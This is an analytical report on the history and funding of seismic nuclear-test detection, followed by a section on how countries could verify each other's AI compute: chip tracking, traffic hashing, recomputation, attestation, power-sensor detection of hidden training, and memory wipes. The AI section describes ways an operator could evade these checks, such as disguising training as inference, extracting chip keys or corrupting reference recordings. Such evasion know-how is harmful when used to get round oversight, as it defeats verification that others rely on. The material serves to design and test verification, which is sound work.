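In fiscal 1997, the Energy Department's research programme for the test-ban treaty had $69.6 million, spread across four national laboratories. Nearly two-thirds was for satellite systems. Another $11.6 million was for seismic methods, more than all outside seismologists were due to receive from the Defense Department's new office. The largest share of the research money had therefore moved to laboratories whose main sponsor also built nuclear weapons.

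The 1997 panel asked for more than $8.8 million a year for outside research and wanted the funding committed for several years. It worried that young researchers would have little reason to specialise in monitoring if the money might disappear while they were training.

Some universities later received large sums from the Defense Department again. Mitchell (2018), in *Geophysical Institute eligible for long-term defense research funding*, reports that the University of Alaska Fairbanks had received nearly $50 million in defence contracts for test monitoring since 2008. In 2018 it won a five-year contract worth up to $46.7 million, or $9.3 million a year. These figures cover more than seismology, because the university had worked on detecting explosions since the 1960s, particularly through sound waves too low for people to hear. The State Department ran a smaller seismic programme, which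 Jih says peaked between 2018 and 2021. By 2024 officials there were looking for a sustainable way to continue it with less money.

### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Energy's programme for detecting nuclear explosions is now much larger than it was in the 1990s. The department's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) gives the budget for Nuclear Detonation Detection as $285.6 million in fiscal 2024. The budget rose to $309.5 million in fiscal 2025 and was $309.0 million in fiscal 2026. The department has requested $318.4 million for fiscal 2027 and attributes the increase to faster work on detecting nuclear tests, including small ones that a country tries to hide.

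These figures cover satellite sensors as well as seismology, and the programme's published budget does not separate the two. In 1997 seismic methods received about a sixth of the department's treaty research budget. The same share today would be about $50 million, but the division may have changed a great deal since. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the laboratories in the programme, received about $29.3 million in both 2025 and 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026).

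If the guess of $50 million is roughly right, seismic research on test detection has about as much money as ARPA's programme had in the early 1980s, after adjusting for inflation, and about a fifth of what ARPA had in 1970. The Energy Department now carries out field experiments with small explosions and uses AI models to help analysts identify suspicious events quickly.

The global network had 152 stations in November 2025, of which 43 were NSF's responsibility, according to EarthScope's *National Geophysical Facility Proposal Summary* (2025). IRIS became EarthScope in 2023, when it merged with a consortium that measures slow movements of the Earth's surface. NSF has awarded EarthScope $200 million over five years to run a National Geophysical Facility. That $40 million a year pays for more than NSF's part of the global network.

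Payments to the University of California, San Diego, give a better idea of what NSF's stations cost. Kindora's *Earthscope Consortium*, a grants-database profile, lists $3.9 million in 2023 and $3.8 million in 2024 for the university's work on the global network and a separate American seismic project. The university spent about $3.1 million on the global network in the year to June 2014. Prices rose by about a third over the next ten years, so support for this part of the network seems to have fallen slightly in real terms.

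The USGS pays for most of the other stations out of its Natural Hazards budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS)* reports that this budget was $198.6 million in fiscal 2025, and that the administration proposed cutting it to $136.5 million the next year. Congress provided $200.1 million. The budget covers volcanoes, landslides and other hazards as well as earthquakes, so the proposed cut does not show what would have happened to the stations. The Interior Department (2026) still lists the global network as a separate programme in its 2027 budget.

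If the combined cost of the global network has kept pace with inflation since 2014, it is now about $12 million a year. That is roughly 4 per cent of the Energy Department's budget for detecting nuclear explosions, although much of that budget goes to satellites.

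## Would the test-detection experts have survived without plate tectonics?

Test detection would almost certainly have survived in the United States without plate tectonics, because other countries kept testing nuclear weapons underground and the American government kept paying people to monitor the tests. Plate tectonics probably had more effect on where those people worked and how freely they could speak.

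Survival could mean any of four things:

- Instruments: stations kept recording waves from distant explosions.
- Money: sponsors kept paying for research on detection and identification.
- Trained people: experienced researchers stayed, and students replaced those who left.
- Independence: some experts worked outside the government and could dispute its claims.

Before plate tectonics, seismologists were already helping companies find oil and engineers design buildings, and they would have gone on doing so without the theory. The claim that plate tectonics kept the experts in work is therefore narrower and harder to defend than the claim that civilian seismology did. ARPA had also built up the field by the mid-1960s, before the theory existed, so the theory could only have helped the experts keep what they already had.

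### How a celebrated science might protect its experts

Universities hire professors mainly to teach and publish, and a professorship can last for decades. If an exciting theory like plate tectonics leads universities to hire more seismologists, some of them can study nuclear tests part of the time and still have a salary when their contracts for that work end after a few years. Their students can go into test detection or other areas of seismology. Tenured professors can also tell Congress that the Air Force is wrong without losing their jobs.

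*Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science*, a 1969 National Research Council report by a committee under Jack Oliver, said that a revolution in the earth sciences appeared to be under way and that seismology had a key role in it. But it credited much of seismology's recent growth to Vela Uniform, and some of the rest to oil exploration, the general post-war expansion of research and the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort of 1957 and 1958. All of these began before the theory of plate tectonics.

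The most direct test would be to count new doctorates in test detection each year before and after 1967. Without that count, the evidence comes from individual careers, and the best-documented ones belong to people who stayed in the field and did well.

Lynn Sykes's career fits the argument best. Sykes wrote a doctoral thesis on surface waves crossing the oceans, which required accurate earthquake locations. That work led to the study of fracture zones and the test of Wilson's theory. In Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's interview *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, Sykes recalls starting with natural earthquakes and gradually moving into test detection. By 1974 Sykes was on the American team negotiating the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Sykes says that only two people then controlled nearly all the information on how to convert seismic measurements into Soviet yields, and that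 both seemed determined to prevent a comprehensive ban. Sykes had a post at Columbia and so could publish competing estimates, and later took part in at least five congressional hearings.

Even so, Sykes had military sponsors while he was building his civilian reputation. Lamont had reported the work on the ridges to ARPA and the Air Force as research for test detection.

Paul Richards also came to the subject from a university, but through wave theory. According to Richards's *Curriculum Vitae*, he finished a doctorate at Caltech in 1970 on waves near the edge of the "shadow" cast by the Earth's core, and joined Columbia the next year. By 1980 he was a full professor and had written a two-volume textbook with Keiiti Aki. His first listed reports on Soviet tests date from 1985, when he was on a year's leave at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Over the next two years he testified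 to three congressional committees, including at a closed hearing on how the government managed its research on yields. He spent a second year at the agency in 1993–94 and could return to Columbia each time.

Oliver and Frank Press were both established before plate tectonics. Press took a doctorate in 1949 and in 1955 became a professor at Caltech, where he also directed the seismological laboratory (Doel, 1997, *Oral history interview with Frank Press*). The American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Jack E. Oliver* (1998) covers Oliver's part in early arms control negotiations and his work on detecting underground explosions from the late 1950s. Both sat on the Berkner panel, which asked for the test-detection money. Plate tectonics made Oliver more famous, but he was already one of the country's leading experts on test detection.

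Carl Romney hardly needed a civilian career. He trained at Berkeley and in 1949 joined an Air Force contractor that was working out how to detect Soviet explosions, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Carl Romney* (1998). He became the Defense Department's leading specialist in the subject. John DeNoyer was teaching at the University of Michigan when he became involved in Vela Uniform, and he later moved into government, where he helped manage the program at ARPA, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with John M. DeNoyer* (1998).

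Of these six people, only Sykes owed his scientific reputation mainly to plate tectonics. University posts mattered to most of them, but universities employed seismologists before the theory and would have continued to without it.

### What the outside experts could do

Experts outside the government mattered most in the argument over Soviet yields. Sykes and others could use open records to challenge official claims that Moscow had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Between 1982 and 1990 the American and Soviet governments renegotiated how to verify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion on peaceful explosions. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) credits those negotiations with changing attitudes towards Soviet compliance and producing new verification procedures. The outside seismologists therefore cannot take all the credit, but without them officials would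 have faced much less informed opposition.

In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that they jointly run seismic stations beside the main test sites in both countries. University seismologists had instruments working in Kazakhstan that summer. A private group could hardly have made such an offer if every competent seismologist had worked for the Air Force or a weapons laboratory.

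Their independence had limits. A university could guarantee a professor's salary but not research funding. Richards joined an Air Force review panel in 1985, and between 2011 and 2019 he led projects funded by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration. Advising the government also let the critics learn things that outsiders could not, so complete separation might have made them less effective.

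Officials also did not have to listen to the experts. After the Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban treaty in 1999, Sykes (2000) challenged what senators had heard about monitoring in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*. Richards was still working on the problem in 2026, when Princeton University (2026) announced his February talk on what happens when policy makers are hostile to a conclusion that technical experts firmly hold.

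### Money followed the mission

Seismology's fame around 1969 did not protect its research budget. Oliver's committee reported that Vela's managers were changing their priorities and that support for basic research was falling markedly. Its members feared that the country would waste the skilled workforce it had just built up. The committee was asking for money and had a reason to sound alarmed, but ARPA was one of the seven agencies that sponsored its work and could easily have corrected a false statement about ARPA's own programme. Over the next decade, ARPA's total seismic budget shrank and the network nearly failed.

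ARPA cut its payments to universities much less than the rest of its seismic budget, which is some evidence that plate tectonics helped the experts survive. The universities' scientific standing may have protected them, but ARPA may simply have spared them because professors cost less than seismic arrays.

Neither the government's interest in other countries' tests nor ARPA's support for the experts depended on plate tectonics. Because underground testing continued, that interest lasted much longer than the government's enthusiasm for any particular kind of research. ARPA also deliberately built up the community of experts. According to DARPA's *Vela*, the agency ran workshops, paid for research in other countries and supported efforts to bring researchers together.

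A well-funded civilian field can even draw people away from verification. In the 1990s, leading seismologists stayed out of the Air Force's unstable university programme, and those with civilian sponsors could afford to do so. This gave the field some security, since people who turned down a verification grant could remain seismologists and might come back, but it left the Air Force without some of the best researchers when it needed them.

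By then the civilian sponsors included the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, set up in about 1977 to pay for research on safer buildings, earthquake prediction and related science. Sykes, who helped to plan it, recounted its history in an interview (Doel (1997)). In 1982 two White House budget officials proposed halving the programme's budget and then ending the programme. Researchers outside the government telephoned and wrote to members of Congress, and the programme survived. It helped that the money went to several states, including Utah, Alaska and South Carolina as well as California. A few years earlier, the fame of plate tectonics had done less to protect the network's own budget.

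Plate tectonics did contribute to this practical work. Strain builds up along a plate boundary at a roughly known rate, so seismologists can estimate when a stretch of fault is likely to break again. If the last earthquake moved the fault by 2 metres and the plates move 4 centimetres a year, the same strain takes about 50 years to build up again. In 1971, Sykes used the theory to pick out places along the Alaskan coast that had gone a long time without a large earthquake, and he later helped make 20-year forecasts for the San Andreas fault. So the theory probably brought seismology some money indirectly. It also took up experts' time. For four years in the 1980s, during the argument over Soviet yields, Sykes spent about a fifth of each year chairing the national council that evaluated earthquake predictions.

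Some civilian work unrelated to plate tectonics helped with detecting nuclear tests. In the 1960s Oliver and Isacks recorded very small earthquakes at high frequencies, where the ground is quieter. Oil prospectors had long worked at some of the same frequencies. Sykes recalled that test-ban researchers became interested in these frequencies around 1980, when they began to consider stations inside the Soviet Union.

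### What happened elsewhere

Infrasound research is the closest example of what happens to a field when governments lose interest. Infrasound is sound too low for people to hear, and a large explosion in the air can send it around the world. After 1945, researchers quickly developed ways to use it to detect nuclear tests. Progress slowed once the 1963 treaty had moved American, Soviet and British tests underground and satellites had taken over much of the atmospheric monitoring. *The IMS Infrasound Network* (Marty, 2019) reports that the field had made little progress for decades when negotiators began work on a comprehensive test ban in 1994.

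When the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, global seismic networks were already running, but there were only a few infrasound research stations. The treaty called for 60. Its preparatory commission certified the first in 2001, had 37 by 2006 and had reached 49 by June 2017. Disputes over land and politics caused part of the delay, so lost expertise does not explain all of it. Infrasound research also had a small budget. In fiscal 1997, the Energy Department budgeted $1.1 million for infrasonic methods and $11.6 million for seismic ones, according to the National Research Council.

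A few civilian scientists had kept infrasound research going. A group at NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, listened for infrasound from tornadoes. *Infrasonics Program*, by Bedard, Nishiyama and colleagues, describes how the group was also represented on a National Academy of Sciences panel on research for the test-ban treaty and advised on the monitoring system. Infrasound research had lost its main purpose and never had a large civilian science to support it, so we cannot tell which of the two caused its decline.

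Its recovery offers better evidence that civilian uses can help. Nobody has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980, so the new stations have had no such test to detect and may never have one. Meanwhile, researchers use the data to follow volcanic eruptions, meteors and winds in the middle atmosphere. Marty, who works for the treaty organisation, considers these uses essential to sustaining the network. That is an insider's judgement, and no budget crisis like the one the seismograph network faced in the 1970s has yet tested it.

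Norway's test-detection institute, NORSAR, shows how experts can keep working without much help from plate tectonics. Under a 1968 agreement, ARPA paid to build and run an array of 22 groups of seismometers spread over 110 kilometres. In April 1976 ARPA announced that it would reduce the array because it now preferred single stations around the world. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes how the staff then worked with American scientists on a much smaller array that used high frequencies to study events up to 3,000 kilometres away. The new array opened in 1985 and became the model for arrays in other countries.

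NORSAR also took on work in earthquake risk and in modelling for oil exploration, and both became substantial parts of its business. Its treaty work later depended on funding from the Norwegian foreign ministry. That funding fell for many years, then recovered by about 2021 to roughly its 1999 level, adjusted for inflation, and NORSAR could recruit a new generation of staff. The comprehensive treaty gives governments a lasting reason to employ such people, because member states have to judge suspicious events for themselves. But few institutes could copy NORSAR, since Norway lies close to a former Soviet test site and its rock is unusually good for recording distant explosions. All three writers spent most of their careers at NORSAR, so they are not neutral judges of its success.

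Britain kept its experts inside the nuclear weapons establishment. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett's *Earthquakes and nuclear war* describes two of the establishment's sites for designing and making warheads and a third, Blacknest, for monitoring other countries' tests. Blacknest shows that a government can maintain this expertise without leaving it to universities. Its researchers have contact with other seismologists, and several gave talks in a session on nuclear monitoring at the 2022 British Seismology Meeting. But employees of a weapons establishment cannot easily dispute their government's claims about another country's tests.

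The Soviet Union began expanding its seismology in about 1960, for much the same reasons as the United States. Plate tectonics can have had little to do with it, since when Sykes visited a Soviet earthquake research station at Garm in Tajikistan in 1971, his hosts could hardly remember an earlier talk on the theory. Soviet expertise in monitoring seems to have lasted, because in 1991 Richards began a series of visits to the Borovoye observatory in Kazakhstan for joint monitoring research. The Soviet state had its own reasons to fund this work, because it was testing weapons and watching a rival, and it controlled science in ways that the American government did not control universities.

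Japan had plenty of seismologists before ARPA's money built up the American field. In *Lynn Sykes* (1997), an earlier interview with Doel in the same series, Sykes attributed this to Japan's frequent earthquakes and recalled that Japanese researchers worked almost entirely on their own country until the 1980s. Earthquakes alone can therefore support a large field. But seismologists who study local earthquakes do not necessarily learn to identify a small explosion on another continent, which Vela paid Americans to do.

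The Vela satellites produced a civilian discovery as surprising as any from the seismographs. The first pair went into orbit in October 1963 to watch for nuclear explosions in space. In 1967 Vela satellites recorded a flash of gamma rays that had not come from a bomb, and in 1973 researchers at Los Alamos announced that such bursts came from deep space. Astronomers later had their own satellites for studying them. The nuclear sensors went on to fly aboard missile-warning satellites and then GPS satellites, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Vela*. Governments kept flying them because they wanted to detect explosions, and the gamma-ray discovery seems not to have affected that decision.

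| Case | Government need after 1963 | Civilian science | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American test seismology | Strong | Large | Continued, with deep cuts |
| Infrasound | Weak until the 1990s | Small | Declined, then revived |
| NORSAR | Strong | Earthquake risk and oil exploration | Continued, with cuts |
| Blacknest | Strong | Of little importance to its funding | Continued inside the weapons establishment |
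| Soviet test seismology | Strong | Large, but with little plate tectonics at first | Continued |
| Vela satellite sensors | Strong | Astronomy, with its own sponsors | Continued |

In every row, government need is enough to explain the outcome. No row shows a detection method that had a large civilian science behind it and that governments stopped needing. American seismology doesn't qualify, because the government never stopped needing it. A case in which the experts kept their skills for 30 years afterward would make the argument for civilian benefits much stronger.

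### Who controlled seismology?

Historians have long disagreed about how military money affected American science during the Cold War. Paul Forman, a historian of physics, argued in 1987 that it had turned physics towards the military's needs while physicists still believed they were in charge. Barth argued in 2003 that seismologists kept control of their field.

Much of what happened in the 1960s supports Barth. Seismologists on the Berkner panel helped to design the programme that then paid them, and asked for broad research as well as better detectors. Lamont used its military contract to study the mid-ocean ridges and the Earth's core. Researchers could also get funding elsewhere. Oliver and Isacks's project in Tonga and Fiji had so little to do with nuclear tests that they never offered it to the Defense Department. They applied to the National Science Foundation, which accepted the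 proposal at the first attempt. Sykes recalled that the foundation then funded at least half of the proposals it received.

The evidence for distortion is stronger where research came close to policy. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, a historical study, political aims were clearly influencing both sides' scientific arguments at Geneva by 1959. Sykes believes that very conservative officials, particularly at ARPA, later tried to keep the subject of test monitoring closed. If two people could control the methods for estimating Soviet yields in 1974, seismologists as a profession did not control that part of their science. They regained some control by working from open records.

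Choosing the research topics also did not include control over how long the money would last. When ARPA changed its priorities in the late 1960s, Oliver's committee could only protest. Barth's argument therefore fits the questions seismologists asked while money was plentiful well, but it fits estimates of Soviet yields and the years of cuts less well.

### What plate tectonics probably changed

The government's own instruments would almost certainly have survived without plate tectonics because the Air Force needed them. Norway and Britain kept similar ones running for the same reason. The open network's survival is less certain. Plate tectonics did not bring it adequate funding, but the universities that founded IRIS in 1984 wanted better instruments largely to study the Earth. Without the theory, they would probably still have wanted a global network to study earthquake hazards and the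 deep interior, though perhaps a smaller or later one.

Plate tectonics seems to have had little effect on funding for test detection. Funding fell at the height of the theory's success and rose in the early 1980s, when officials were arguing about the yields of Soviet tests. At most, the theory may have helped universities keep their share of the funding.

A core of trained people would very likely have remained. Romney's career began before plate tectonics, Press and Oliver were already established, and Vela was training others. The theory may well have attracted students who later moved into test detection, as Sykes did, but only a count of students and their later jobs could show how many. Civilian seismology as a whole probably mattered more than the theory, since it gave people somewhere to work between verification contracts.

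Without plate tectonics, the experts would have been most likely to lose their independence. Britain kept its experts at Blacknest, but few of them were free to contradict the government. American universities employed seismologists for many reasons, so some critics would probably have emerged anyway, as Richards did from wave theory. But there might have been fewer, and without Sykes the challenge to the official figures for Soviet tests could have come later or carried less weight.

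## How could one country check what another does with its AI computers?

An underground explosion sends waves across borders, so American seismologists could study Soviet tests without Soviet help. AI computers give off no comparable signal. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that a country acting alone can learn about another's AI activities in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but cannot reliably learn what the chips are calculating. To learn that, it needs the other country's cooperation, which would also have been needed for the on-site inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on in 1963.

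AI verification means checking claims about how someone develops or uses AI, without exposing their secrets. The most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, because anyone who copied them could run the model.

### Three claims to check

Developers train a model by having chips process data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Most AI chips can do both, so knowing that a country has the chips is not enough to tell what it uses them for.

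Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims that a government might want to check:

- These chips only run finished models and do not train new ones.
- The model running on these chips is the one that passed its tests.
- This training run follows the agreed code and data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND-led report, says verifiers have to confirm that declared work is what the operator claims and rule out undeclared work, both in known data centres and in hidden ones. The second task is necessary because an operator could truthfully declare that its chips answered a million requests with an approved model, and still have trained a forbidden model on the same chips overnight.

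### Counting the chips

The simplest method needs only access to the buildings. Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and record their locations, look for tampering and install cameras. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says governments could do this almost immediately. MIRI, which believes that advanced AI built under current conditions would probably kill everyone, recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, partly because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow and so easier to watch.

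Chips could also report their own locations. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. To prove its identity, the chip signs the reply with a secret key stored inside it. MIRI warns that current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and answering from somewhere else.

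Inspectors can't tell from a count what the chips are doing, and they can count only the chips they know about. Small sites matter too. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread a training run across several data centres with little loss of efficiency.

Sending inspectors has plenty of precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties for *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* The parties to two-country treaties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution about 47 per cent of the time.

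The comparison with AI is weaker on what inspectors would look for. The Americans at the factory gate were looking for one type of missile, whereas a cluster of AI chips looks the same whether it is training a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI capabilities also change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need frequent revision. People qualified to inspect AI would be expensive too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million.

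### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

To find out what the chips do, a verifier needs records that the operator cannot quietly rewrite. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to make them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, fits such devices into a complete system. It would work like this:

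1. A network tap, which copies the signals in a cable, sits on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world.
2. The tap converts each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short string of digits that acts as a fingerprint. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
3. The verifier receives only the hashes. They travel through a glass splitter that gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
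4. The operator stores the original data and keeps a list of which job each stretch belonged to.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a secure computer.
6. The secure computer repeats the declared work, which is called recomputation, and compares the results. Only the verdict leaves.

The operator hands over the hashes before learning which records the verifier will pick, so it cannot alter only those records. The same system can check whether a model is the one that passed its tests. The operator hands over a hash of the model's weights when the model is tested. If recomputation with those weights reproduces the later replies, they almost certainly came from the tested model.

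Sampling keeps the cost down. Suppose the verifier recomputes 1 per cent of all batches (groups of requests that the chips process together), and 300 batches are false. Each false batch has a 99 per cent chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

or about 95 per cent. With only 30 false batches it would be 26 per cent. A government that wants to cheat in secret has to worry about being caught even once, so a modest sampling rate may be enough to deter it from cheating on a large scale.

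The same formula shows how many checks a verifier needs. If 1 per cent of records are false, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether there are a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. If 0.1 per cent are false, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks. The verifier therefore doesn't need a bigger computer for a bigger data centre, but more cheating could go undetected there because the same percentage covers more work. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.1 per cent of the work is what 100 chips do.

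All these figures hold only if recomputation exposes every false batch in the sample. If it exposed only half of them, the 95 per cent in the first example would fall to 78 per cent.

The taps also do not stop an operator from doing hidden work inside the building. They make it hard to get the results out, provided that guards and sensors rule out other cables and radio links. Cankaya thinks verifiers could realistically hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second but could not eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a trillion bytes of weights, about the size of a very large model, would take some 250 years, but short messages would still get through.

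Checking a training run is harder. In principle, the secure computer could start from a saved copy of the partly trained model, run the declared code on the declared data and compare the result with the next saved copy. But chips exchange far more data with each other during training than with the outside world during inference. The taps would have to handle that internal traffic, or the monitored area would have to include the whole cluster. Baker and colleagues also consider it an unsolved problem to recognise code and data designed to pass such a check.

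### When honest machines disagree

Even when an operator is honest, rerunning its work rarely gives exactly the same result. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips do enormous numbers of these additions, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests arrive at once.

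A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects those that follow, so a tiny difference can change the rest of the reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ran the same prompt through the same model 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different replies.

Their own method stops the differences from spreading by having the checking computer go through the operator's reply instead of writing a new one. At each position, the computer works out which token the declared model would have chosen next. This is also faster than writing a reply, because the computer can process all the positions together.

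Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the operator and the verifier have to use the same random numbers. Each possible token gets a total of

ℓ + T × g

where ℓ is the model's own score for the token, g is the shared random number for it, and T is a setting that controls how varied the replies are. The model picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the checking computer gets 5.30 for "river" and 5.29 for "stream", and the operator's reply has "stream". The gap is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the reply had a token with a total of 2.10, the gap would be 3.20, and a different model or a false setting would be a likelier explanation. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from machines known to be honest.

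In the tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. But if 2 per cent of tokens differed at random, only about one 300-token reply in 400 would match all the way through, so a verifier who insisted on perfect matches would accuse nearly every honest operator. Karvonen and colleagues instead measured how large the mismatches were, and could tell a model from a cheaper copy with coarsely rounded weights almost perfectly after 300 tokens.

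The method was less sensitive when the honest results came from two generations of Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H200. For one model, results normally varied so much between the chips that a change in T from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect. Seismologists had a similar problem with mismatched instruments before the standardised network.

Cankaya would rather reproduce the original work exactly, because any difference that the verifier tolerates leaves room for hidden information. The operator would record the type of chip, the weights, the software, how the chips divided the work and the size of each batch. With these details, the checking computer can do the additions in their original order. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the extra record is short. Cankaya has done this for a model with about 4 billion weights, using software not yet optimised for speed. Cankaya's work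 and the tests by Karvonen and colleagues both dealt with inference, so they provide little evidence of how well recomputation would work for training.

### A computer that both sides trust

Recomputation needs a computer that will neither leak the operator's secrets nor give the verifier a false result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

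One possible basis for trust is attestation, in which a chip cryptographically signs a statement about the software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its software and signs the hash with the key, and the verifier checks the signature. If the approved software will load only certain weights, attestation can also help show which model is running. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with such features for ordinary computer security.

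Those features are much less convincing between rival governments. A government that has the chips in its own buildings has as much time as it wants to attack them, and the other side may not trust the manufacturer. Researchers have shown that someone could sabotage a chip during manufacture in a way that is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

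The two countries could instead use a data centre they both trust, or at least a room they both guard. Cankaya proposes putting three small computer clusters there, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each with parts from different suppliers. All three receive the same data and do the same check. A result leaves the room only if all three outputs match, and both sides see exactly what leaves. The installation might fit in three server racks.

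Each cluster could even use fast commercial chips that nobody fully trusts. A small, simple computer would send the fast chips the input but not the answer the operator had declared. A sabotaged chip would then have no declared answer to copy, so the easiest way to produce the right answer would be to do the calculation.

Leaks would matter more here than in the main data centre, because the verifier's equipment would handle the operator's weights and customer data. A deliberate malfunction could pass one bit of information to the outside, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many malfunctions to tolerate.

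Zero-knowledge proofs might one day remove the need for the room. They prove mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers that went into it. Karvonen and colleagues consider them impractical for now. They cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. Someone else had extrapolated that time to about 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. Cankaya is more hopeful, because that one pass covered 2,048 tokens and a verifier can check a finished reply in a single pass. On that basis, proofs for a sample of 300 replies would take less than three days on one A100. The proofs still would not match the chips' rounding exactly, because they use whole numbers.

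### Looking for undeclared work

Recomputation tests only the work an operator has declared. To find out whether there was other work, verifiers could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, which means subtracting the chip-hours they have verified from the total available. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verified work accounts for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are equivalent to about 278 chips running all month, and verifiers can judge whether that is enough for a forbidden training run.

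A more direct check is to clamp a current sensor around a chip's power cable. The current rises and falls with the chip's work, and the operator's software has no control over the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces from one Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of workload. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out mainly because the chip adjusts the model's weights at the end of each step, which causes a brief dip in power.

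Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the hardest one 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and adding a rule for detecting the dip raised that to at least 98 per cent.

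A verifier cannot collect examples of disguises that nobody has invented yet. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that instead uses recordings of permitted work only and flags anything that looks different. In tests on an H200 GPU, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

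The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so a verifier would have noticed the mistake. A corrupt recording was more dangerous, because the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Kimpson also used a small model (168 million weights) and did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the monitor.

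One false alarm is not enough to establish a rate. But if each of 100,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, the verifier would have more than 11,000 to investigate every hour. The Geneva experts had worried about 20 to 100 suspicious earthquakes a year. A working system would need a much lower false-alarm rate per chip, or a way to dismiss most alarms with little effort, perhaps by recomputing the work from the flagged minutes.

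Memory erasure instead makes hidden work hard to continue. A training run has to store its half-trained model from one hour to the next. If the operator regularly has to fill all of the computers' memory with numbers the verifier chooses, there is nowhere to keep that model.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how to prove that this has happened. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the operator's machines use it to calculate a label for every location in memory. The label for location n is

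L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

where H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are locations with labels already calculated, and ‖ means joining the items end to end. The verifier then asks for labels from random locations and allows very little time for each reply. An operator that had kept something else in memory would have to recalculate the missing labels, and each depends on a long chain of others. Amodo allowed one millisecond. Its processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recalculating a label would take at least 65,536.

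Amodo estimates from tests on a machine with H200s that erasing one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Erasing the disks too could take more than 24 hours, because they slow down once their fast cache is full. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 in Amodo's test. The operator must also erase everything at once, because otherwise it could move data from one device to another. The erasing software always occupies some memory, though Amodo expects to keep this below one gigabyte.

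### What is ready?

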